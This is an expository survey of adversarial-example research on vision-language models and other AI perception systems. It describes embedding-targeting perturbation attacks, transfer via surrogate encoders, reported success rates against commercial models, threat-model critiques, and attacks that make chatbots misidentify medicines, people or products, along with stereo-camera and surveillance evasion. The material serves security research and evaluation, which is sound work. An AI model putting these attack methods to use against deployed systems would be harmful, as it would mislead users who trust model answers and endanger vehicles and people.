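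The image encoder is usually a small part of a vision-language model, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked. Many encoders cut the picture into square patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can be cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16. The encoder produces a vector, called an embedding, for each patch, and often one more that summarises the whole picture.

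The language model's only information about a picture is the vectors the encoder produces. If the encoder turns a photograph of a tank into vectors typical of an ambulance, the language model cannot correct the error and will fluently describe an ambulance. Zini and colleagues caused this error in Granite-Vision, a small open model from IBM, by changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255.

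Partial errors can be just as hard to spot in the model's answer. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) perturbed a photograph of a dog towards one of a cat and gave it to Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The model described a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps, combining the cat from the second photograph with the steps from the first. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, because the language model turns conflicting signals into one plausible scene.

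### Moving one picture's embedding towards another's

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a similar one. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moved each picture's vector closer (again in cosine similarity) to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. A photograph of a dog therefore ends up close to the words "a photo of a dog" and to other photographs of dogs, even if their pixels have almost nothing in common.

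With such embeddings, an attacker can aim for a particular meaning without needing a list of labels. The attacker takes a source picture x, say of a tank, and a target picture t, say of an ambulance, and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the image encoder. The picture should still show people a tank, while its embedding moves towards the ambulance's. Projected gradient descent can carry out this search almost unchanged. The gradient only has to pass back through the encoder, which keeps the attack cheap even when the language model is enormous.

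A single summary vector leaves out much of what is in a picture, so recent attacks also match the vectors of patches. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sorts each picture's patches into ten groups with similar vectors, then pairs the groups of one picture with those of the other. In a trial with 100 pairs of pictures, this raised the average success rate on six commercial models from 69.2% to 85.5%.

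The formula contains no words, so the attack does not depend on what the user asks. Zhang and colleagues compared their version of the attack with a method that optimises the picture to make Qwen3-VL more likely to name the target when asked for the main object. That method did better on that question but worse when the model had to describe the picture in a sentence, confirm that the target was there or deny that the source was.

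### Why the pictures work on other models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot compute the gradients. They can instead run the search on open encoders, which serve as surrogates, and submit the finished picture to the closed model. With M surrogates, f₁ to f_M, the search minimises the sum

[1 − cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t))] + … + [1 − cos(f_M(x + δ), f_M(t))]

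within the same budget.

A perturbation optimized on a surrogate encoder can also mislead a closed model because encoders trained on similar pictures tend to rely on some of the same features. If the perturbation imitates a shared feature of the target, it will affect the closed model too. But every encoder also has quirks, and a search on a single surrogate can exploit them. Adding a second surrogate makes the search less likely to select perturbations that depend on the first one's quirks.

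In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) replaced their three CLIP encoders with one. The attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Using surrogates that differ from one another also helps attacks transfer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added two surrogates to three earlier attacks that had used only CLIP encoders. The additions were InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. All three attacks improved on all six open models tested. The oldest, M-Attack, rose from 53.8% to 65.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.1% to 66.1% on InternVL3-78B.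 All three gained most on InternVL3-78B, probably because it is a larger relative of one of the new surrogates, though the newer InternVL3.5-14B showed no such extra gain.

Attackers can also vary the picture during the search to make the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel values. Jia and colleagues optimise each perturbation on five copies of the picture with different brightness and randomly shifted colours. Without this step, the success rate in their 100-pair trial dropped from 85.5% to 67.5%.

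Steering a model toward a chosen description is much harder than changing the description it gives. Zini and colleagues tried both on 1,000 pictures, with full access to the encoders and perturbations limited to ε = 0.05. When they pushed a picture's embedding away from the original, the meaning of the description changed at least 93% of the time for each of the four models. When they pushed it toward the embedding of a random target picture, they succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

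Moving the picture's embedding to the ambulance is harder than moving it away from the tank, because fewer directions lead there. Transfer adds to the difficulty, because a closed model's encoder may also stop placing the picture among the tanks without placing it among the ambulances. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they adapted PA-Attack, which treats the embedding as a whole rather than patch by patch, to aim for a target. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the rate at which Qwen3-VL denied that the source object was there rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model still named the target as the main object only about 0.5% of the time.

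The 2% success rate against Phi-3.5-Vision is weak evidence that the model is robust. A budget of 0.20 permits every perturbation that a budget of 0.05 permits, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger budget. Yet the success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% with the larger budget. The search, which stopped after 50 steps, evidently did not use the additional range.

### Success rates on closed models

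Three studies from 2026 measured targeted attacks on commercial models in nearly the same way. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues published theirs in May, and Jia and colleagues published theirs in October. Each study used 1,000 random pairs of pictures, with sources from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and targets from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each team used open surrogate models to perturb the source pictures, with a budget of 16/255, and then asked the commercial models to describe the results. The table gives the share of pairs for which the description matched the target.

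| Model | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76.8% (Opus), 72.9% (Sonnet) | 69.2% | 74.4% (Sonnet) |
| Claude 4.7 | – | 76.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6% |
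| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | – | 70.2% | 78.9% (Flash-Lite) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. Their attack succeeded on 66.7% of pairs on average, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack they tried on the same models.

The three results for GPT-5.4 differ by more than 20 percentage points. The model's name is the same in all three studies, so most of the difference probably comes from the attacks, although the instructions to the model and the scoring also varied slightly. A low success rate may therefore only mean that nobody has yet found a good attack. Comparisons between models also depend on the attack. Wang and colleagues report that M-Attack, which dates from 2025, succeeded on 68.1% of pairs with the older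 GPT-4o but only 23.0% with GPT-5.4, while their own attack succeeded on 92.5% and 60.8%. GPT-5.4 was harder to fool in both cases, but M-Attack succeeded about three times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4, and their own attack only about 1.5 times as often.

Newer models were not always more resistant to Jia's attack. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on the GPT-5.6 models, but it rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

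For the six earlier commercial models in their study, Jia and colleagues found that source and target images were about as similar in successful attacks (average CLIP similarity 0.475) as in failed ones (0.466), so the successes did not come mainly from pairs that already looked alike. Image content does seem to make some difference. Wang and colleagues report that their attack is less effective when the target is full of dense text and the source has strong black-and-white patterns.

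Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of three models that reason before they answer. With reasoning, the attack's success rate was 46.1% on GPT-5.4 (44.5% without), 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 (76.8% without) and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash (50.8% without). Repeated runs varied by two or three points, so reasoning made no clear difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the perturbation takes effect before the reasoning begins, which is consistent with how these models are usually built. But the models only had to describe a picture, which leaves little room for reasoning to help. A model that can enlarge parts of the picture and look again, or that has some reason to check its first interpretation, might do better.

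### How the scoring affects the results

In all three studies, the commercial model described both the perturbed picture and the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success, though Jia and colleagues also accepted exactly 0.5. GPT-4o's instructions defined scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as "same subject but different perspectives or missing details", so the success rates mostly measure how often the model described the target's main subject when shown the perturbed picture. Wang and colleagues also calculated success rates for stricter thresholds.

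| Pass mark | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 40.8% | 51.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.7% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

A third of the successes on GPT-5.4 disappear when the pass mark rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The 3.0% success rate at a pass mark of 0.9 is too harsh a measure, though, because even two accurate descriptions of the same photograph could differ enough to score below that.

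Yuan and colleagues checked the ratings against a simpler measure on 100 pairs. GPT-4o extracted up to three nouns from the description of the target, and the researchers looked for them in the description of the perturbed picture. At least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but all of them appeared in only 20% and 28%. This agrees with the ratings, which also showed that the models often described the target's main subject but seldom its full scene.

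Unrelated descriptions rarely pass as matches by chance. Under the same scoring, several older attacks succeeded on no more than 1% of pairs with the commercial models. The open model Gemma 3 was an exception in Yuan's study. Four attacks that failed on almost every other model scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma 3, so some of its matches probably had little to do with the perturbation.

The scoring also ignores whether the source is still in the description. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the score high if one text only added information, so a description of both the tank and the ambulance could pass. Zhang and colleagues object that such scores measure how much of the target has appeared without measuring how much of the source remains.

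### Whether people can see the change

A budget of 16/255 lets every colour value change by up to about 6% of its range. Viewers would probably notice many of these perturbations, since Redgrave and Czajka found that people notice even perturbations of 4/255 with some consistency.

Wang and colleagues report two measures of image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pictures pixel by pixel, averaged 28.2 decibels. That corresponds to a typical change of about 10 of the 255 brightness steps, so the attack uses much of the change it is allowed at almost every pixel. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.73. Jia and colleagues report slightly better values, but only for three pictures. The studies rely on such measures and sample pictures rather than on viewers' reports.

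A model that calls a tank an ambulance is wrong even if the picture is visibly speckled, provided that people would still call it a tank. They probably would for most of these pictures, but nobody checked. The search is designed to add features that several encoders associate with the target, and in Elsayed's experiment such perturbations swayed people too, although the perturbations were allowed to be larger and people saw the pictures only very briefly. Some pictures might therefore contain faint traces of the target that an attentive viewer could make out.

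Attacks transfer much less reliably when the perturbation budget is smaller. Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs at several values of ε and averaged the success rates for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average was 80.0% at 32/255, 60.0% at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

### Smaller changes with full access

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether open vision-language models can withstand changes of 4/255, as the 4.0% might suggest. They used a white-box setting and did not test whether the pictures would transfer to other models. Their attack aligns the vectors that the language model receives, position by position, so that the vectors for the top left corner of the source come to resemble those for the top left corner of the target.

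They also used a stricter definition of success. The model had to name the target as the main object and answer that the target was in the picture and the source was not. They asked each question in a new conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers. Nobody compared its judgements with human judgements.

On 469 pairs of photographs, Qwen3-VL met all three conditions 8.7% of the time with perturbations of 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. A much smaller perturbation was often enough to make the model report that the target was present. At 4/255 it did so in 80.6% of cases, but in more than half of those it failed to name the target as the main object or still reported the source. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave similar results.

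Videos needed even smaller changes than photographs. At 1/255, a single brightness step, the attack fully succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs of videos. In one pair, the attack altered a film scene to make Qwen3-VL interpret it as somebody peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but its description kept the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the original film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video. The videos and photographs came from different collections, so the experiment does not show that videos are inherently easier to attack. The perturbed frames also went into the model without the compression that uploaded videos usually undergo.

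At 4/255, an attacker with the model's weights succeeded 38.2% of the time, while Yuan's transfer attack reached 4.0% by a more lenient standard. The models and pictures were different, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much access to the weights helps. Zhang's attack made too little progress on another open model, LLaVA-1.5, for the team to report a result. But it did replace the content that two models recognized in images, at a perturbation budget where transfer attacks almost always fail. The failures of transfer attacks are therefore poor evidence that a closed model's encoder is stable under such small changes.

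## Adversarial examples as security tests

A perturbation that makes GPT-5.4 describe a tank as an ambulance shows that the model can make this mistake, but not that anyone could gain from it. A security test starts from a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, and its result applies only to attackers who fit that model.

A banned visitor trying to get past a camera at the door of a secure building only needs an untargeted attack, since any failure to recognise them will do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* points out that somebody without a pass needs a targeted attack, because the camera has to recognise them as a particular pass holder.

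The outcome also depends on who moves first. If attackers must move first, the defender can collect their inputs, train on them and usually win. Websites were in the attacker's position when they used text CAPTCHAs, distorted words meant to keep software out. They published their distortions first, and by 2013 other people had trained networks to read them. A white-box test assumes that the defender moves first, because the attacker needs an existing model to compute its gradient.

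Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that most threat models describe an attacker facing a single model, whereas companies run systems in which the model is one component. Papers on spam, for instance, typically assume that one classifier reads a post and blocks or allows it, and that the spammer sees the decision immediately. Users of many real systems cannot tell whether, when or why the software reacted to their input. An attacker who never sees the model's outputs cannot use them to estimate a gradient.

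### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues focus mostly on the attacker's action space, the set of inputs the attacker can submit. They distinguish five action spaces and look for a real setting for each.

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | A real setting |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with a change that people cannot detect | none found |
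| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any change that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | any input that seems genuine to people | getting past face recognition while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | any input with a certain content or function | spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

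A pirate streaming tonight's boxing match has to start from that footage, but a spammer can design a new advertisement from scratch to get past the filter, because any version will do.

The attacks also differ in who is watching and what they want. The pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed, while the guards want to keep intruders out. But the guards do not know the face of everyone on the banned list, so a disguise only has to look like some real person's uncovered face. The phone thief can hold up anything that works, because nobody is watching.

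Some settings fit a category only under extra assumptions. Gilmer and colleagues consider a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant, such as an order to buy something. The advertisement needs to sound innocent only if somebody is listening and the assistant obeys without replying aloud. If the assistant does reply, the listener will hear about the purchase anyway.

They searched for a product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no convincing case. A subtler change often helps the attacker because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change would make a more visible one or start from a different picture.

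### The case against small perturbations

Most research on defences had nevertheless used rules close to those in the first row of the table. The attacker receives a random test image and may change it within a small ℓp budget. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of which presented their defences as improvements in security.

Their objection starts from the premise that a defence improves security only if it stops some attacker. A claim of improved security therefore needs a realistic attacker who is bound by the rules of the test. The second premise, drawn from the search for real settings, is that attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible, and those who don't usually have an easier method.

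The stop sign was the most common example in the reviewed papers. Making a subtle perturbation that survives changes of light, angle and distance takes skill, and the perturbation may not transfer to the system in the car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They could also put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign.

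Other examples have similar problems. Researchers designed patterned glasses that made a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else, but at a guarded entrance, a good prosthetic mask would fool both the system and the guard. Others suggested altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who looks at the image would see the real amount, so an ordinary forgery might work better.

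The cheapest method of all is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is e and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 tries and a 90% chance in 45. Many defences against small perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes it easier for an attacker to succeed by trying repeatedly.

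People with no apparent expertise had already fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, in a similar way. They posted their successes on Twitter, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the security case for defending against small perturbations was weak. They did not want the research to stop, but recommended that researchers either study a realistic attacker or present their work as a contribution to machine learning in general.

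The argument is persuasive about the papers it criticises, but its premises do not hold equally well in every setting. The claim that attackers seldom need to make their changes invisible depends on a 2018 search by five researchers, who describe their scenarios as sketches. The test set attack works only for an attacker who can choose what to submit. A pirate who wants to stream tonight's match, for example, gains nothing from the filter missing other matches if it recognises that one.

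The fallen stop sign is a better example. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to make the cars safe when a sign is missing. A car that can cope with a missing sign may also cope with one it fails to recognise. It might still have trouble with a stop sign it reads as some other sign, because it has false information rather than none. A sign lying on the ground is also more likely to attract a repair crew than one with a few stickers.

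### A leading defence that scored zero

Gilmer and colleagues also showed by experiment that a defence may offer little protection against attacks outside the rules it was built for. They used the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST's handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

The new attack ignored the limit and changed only the background. It did not change any pixel brighter than 0.7, or any pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. It could set the remaining pixels to any value. The digits were still readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

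A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no access to the network's weights, design or training data, and took a median of six tries to find an error.

Training with a larger budget would not solve this problem, because a budget large enough to include the altered images would also include images of other digits. The network did what its designers trained it to do and scored excellently under the usual rules, but that score did not reveal that an attacker can get a recognisable picture past a filter by scribbling in the margins.

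### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a classifier that gets a larger share of possible inputs wrong should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a passage of his own. For ordinary use, he says, the main concern is how often the model will receive an input it gets wrong. For security, it matters more whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it reliably and use it against other models.

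His example is the fast gradient sign method, which turns each photograph into exactly one altered photograph for a fixed perturbation budget. A single point has no volume in the space of possible images, so measuring the volume of errors would not detect these. Yet the altered photograph fools most undefended networks, and anyone with the gradient can produce it in one step.

Suppose one classifier gets 1% of ordinary photographs wrong, with no pattern to its errors. Another gets only 0.1% wrong but also fails on any photograph with a certain sticker in it. The second has the better test score, but an attacker would much rather target it, because the sticker causes an error every time.

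The test set attack can still do harm under Goodfellow's view. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that an attacker who has found one input that a system gets wrong can send it again and again, so a system that rarely erred in testing may then get most of its inputs wrong. In the same lecture, Goodfellow agrees with his co-authors about the usual rules, calling perturbations within an ℓp budget a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but is not a current security problem.

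### When users trust the model's account

Eight years later, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, described a setting in which attackers do benefit from subtlety. (This team is different from Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, who altered photographs and videos with full access to the models.) People now ask chatbots whether a photograph is genuine, who is in it or which of two products to buy, and assume that the model interprets the picture as they do. If an attacker has perturbed the picture, the model may misidentify what it shows, and the user then receives the attacker's falsehood from a source they trust. An obvious alteration would make the user suspicious, so the attack works best when they notice nothing wrong.

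The threat model has three parties: the attacker, the model and an observer, who is usually the user. The attacker controls the picture and, in some settings, the question, and does not have the commercial model's weights but can test a picture privately before publishing it. An attack succeeds if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and the observer accepts the picture as what it appears to be. The model follows its instructions and policies throughout, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help.

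To work out which attacks are possible in principle, Zhang and colleagues imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. This attacker shows one picture to the user and a different one to the model, which answers truthfully about the picture it received. If even this attacker could not obtain a particular answer, no perturbation of the picture could obtain it by changing what the model perceives.

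For example, the attacker might want a chatbot to announce that Elon Musk has died. If a user asks who died today, no picture will make a well-informed model answer "Elon Musk", because it can check the news. But if the attacker also writes the question, they can show users a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, show the model a photograph of Musk and ask, "Who is it?" The model truthfully answers "Elon Musk", and anyone who reads the answer below the headline will think he has died.

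Real attackers can only approximate this control. Zhang and colleagues did so with projected gradient descent on several open CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used old techniques so that their results would show the least an attacker could achieve.

In one experiment, they took portraits of ten public figures and perturbed each portrait towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. In another, they perturbed eight photographs of historical events, including the moon landing, towards the words "fake news" and asked about each photograph five times. The table gives the results.

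| Model | Judged the historical photograph fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini | 100.0% (3 Pro Image Preview) | 22.2% (3.1 Pro) | 84.4% (3.1 Pro) |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

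Zhang and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the portrait experiment because these models decline to identify people in pictures. They summarise their success rates as 22% to 100% across six models. This range combines the targeted results for portraits with tests in which perturbed pictures got past content filters, and the 100% comes from the filter tests.

The results for historical photographs are harder to interpret. The paper describes success in one place as the model calling the event fake and in another as calling the image fake. Because the image had been altered, some of the "fake" verdicts may have been correct judgements about the file rather than false ones about history. When Zhang and colleagues showed models a perturbed portrait beside the original and asked which one had been manipulated, the models picked the right one and pointed to its visible noise.

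Other cases are less ambiguous. Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of its package towards a supplement for pregnant women and asked six models whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of the models answered yes all five times. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. However, the test used a single picture, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. In a similar case, Grok approved a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, after the picture was perturbed towards an edible oyster mushroom.

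The attack also changed shopping advice. All the models recommended a $440 Casio watch over a $50 watch. After Zhang and colleagues perturbed the picture of the $50 watch towards a Rolex, all of them recommended that watch instead. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, recommended a watch made of candy from a screenshot of Amazon search results after the attack had perturbed the watch's picture towards an Apple Watch.

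### Where the attack fails

Text in the picture makes the attack much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models misidentify the subject of a news article from a screenshot. When they perturbed only the photograph, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could still read the words around it. Perturbing the entire screenshot fooled some of the models. Even then, when asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the article and found the correct name. The attack on medicine packages needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 because the packages also have text on them.

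A long answer can also expose the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes, it praised their "Air Jordan styling", although the shoes in the picture had no brand. In another test, it warned that a common painkiller could harm an unborn baby, but it also named Roaccutane. Asking for a single sentence removed the name and kept the false warning, but an attacker can only do this if they control the question.

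Smaller perturbation budgets also weaken the attack. At 4/255, models almost never named the person the attacker had chosen. But some comparisons are more fragile, and a perturbation of that size towards a toy watch was enough to make most models stop preferring an Apple Watch.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the success rates measure only the model's answers, although the study defines an attack as successful only if the observer accepts the picture. Zhang and colleagues admit that attentive users could spot some perturbations, especially in high-resolution pictures, but argue that a rumour can spread even if it fools only some readers. This argument is plausible for rumours, but less so for a grainy picture of a medicine that the user is holding.

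The study meets much of the challenge from Gilmer and colleagues. It names attackers with clear motives, such as a seller who wants a better recommendation, and tests their attacks against real products. These attackers have no obvious simpler option equivalent to knocking over the sign. A seller could post a photograph of a real Rolex, but the customer would see a Rolex and complain when something else arrived. A forged screenshot of a chatbot's answer would be easier to make than a perturbation, but it would not deceive somebody who asks the chatbot themselves.

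Even so, these attackers do not need to make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original. Users rarely have the original for comparison, so the altered picture only has to look like an ordinary photograph of the right thing. The attacker can also choose which photograph to start from and discard those that do not work. Most of these pictures are what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious inputs. A defence that works on random photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 would make the attack harder, but the attacker could still use other pictures, make larger changes or try again.

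### Attacks on driving systems

An attacker who wants to mislead a car usually cannot edit the pixels its camera records, so they have to change something in the street. The change has to work from several distances and angles. The best-known example is the stop sign to which Eykholt and others attached stickers in a 2018 study. Gilmer and colleagues describe the result as far from subtle. The stop sign showed that an adversarial example could be a physical object, but an error by a sign classifier does not necessarily lead to a crash.

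Recent work has turned to how vehicles judge distance. Many use a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and measures the disparity, d, which is how many pixels the point has shifted between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so

distance = k / d,

where k depends on the lenses and the gap between them. With a made-up camera for which k is 84, a point with a disparity of 12 pixels is 7 metres away.

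To find the matching point, the software compares small areas of the two pictures and picks the disparity with the lowest matching cost, C. Repeating patterns cause trouble because several areas look the same. As *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it, if a pattern repeats every s pixels, then at any point x

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n.

If stripes on the object 7 metres away repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels fit almost as well as the correct 12. The software may place the object at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

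Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that attackers can control this error closely using simple repeating patterns, without sophisticated machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. They found it in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines a stereo camera with laser measurements, and two popular commercial cameras. With one of these cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

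The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and a complete driving system judged part of the car to be closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking. In a simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour. This is stronger evidence of danger than a misread sign, because the error passed through the rest of the software and changed what the vehicle did.

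Not every striped object has this effect. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a plain repeating pattern changed the estimated distance only from 7 metres to 7.1. A small patch worked only when its pattern, including the intervals between its parts, was optimised. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) also uses optimisation, to create a texture that covers an object and makes it blend into the background from different viewpoints. In a full set of driving software, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

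It is less clear who would carry out such an attack. Here too, an attacker could presumably use a simpler method, such as throwing a cardboard box in front of the car to make it brake. However, a projected pattern can disappear after half a second and leave nothing on the road.

The problem is worth fixing even if no such attacker is found. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that the same errors can arise naturally, for example from the regular stripes of a fence. The team therefore changed the software to detect repeating patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, instead of just training models on more examples.

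### Attacks outside research

Attackers have used adversarial examples in the broad sense for decades. Spammers have disguised suspicious words and put their advertisements into images. Gilmer and colleagues cite a report that pirates hid films inside 360-degree videos to get them past YouTube's copyright filter. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in industry and found evidence that attackers had got around AI systems in practice.

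Evidence of criminals using optimised perturbations is much harder to find. Apruzzese and colleagues write that, in the few recorded attacks on machine-learning systems, the attackers guessed or followed rules of thumb. In one case study, they examined web pages that had confused a security company's detector of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They found no evidence of adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

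Cost is one likely reason. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

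Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, likewise argue that most companies do not immediately need robust models, either because an attack is unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model would work better. For example, a voice assistant that announces every command it receives makes hidden commands less useful without any change to its speech recognition.

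The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these methods. When a detector misses a phishing page, its owner may never find out, or may take it for an ordinary error. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still discussed what platforms should do if attacks like theirs began to appear outside the laboratory.

Opponents of surveillance have started to try adversarial patterns in public. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security professional, covered a Toyota in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock, whose licence-plate readers the police use. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he had spent a year training a program that generates a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object underneath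 and then tries again. He said that its patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried and that the drive had proved the pattern effective. These claims rest on his own account, and the video of the test had not yet been published.

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports watching a patterned shirt by Simon Weckert do something similar. Both designs are conspicuous and neither hides anything from a person who looks at the footage, but they may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid automatic tracking.

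## How robustness is measured and what defences achieve

Tests of a defence usually report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a network labels 930 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack within the perturbation budget changes its answer on 200 of those 930. Its measured robust accuracy is 73%. If the attack missed perturbations that would have fooled the network on another 100 photographs, the true value is 63%. The measured value is an upper bound because an attack can find errors but can't show that there are no others, so a weak attack makes a model seem more robust than it is.

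Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable for most practical models. A mathematical proof, or certificate, can supply a lower bound by showing that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer on certain inputs. The true value then lies in between:

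certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

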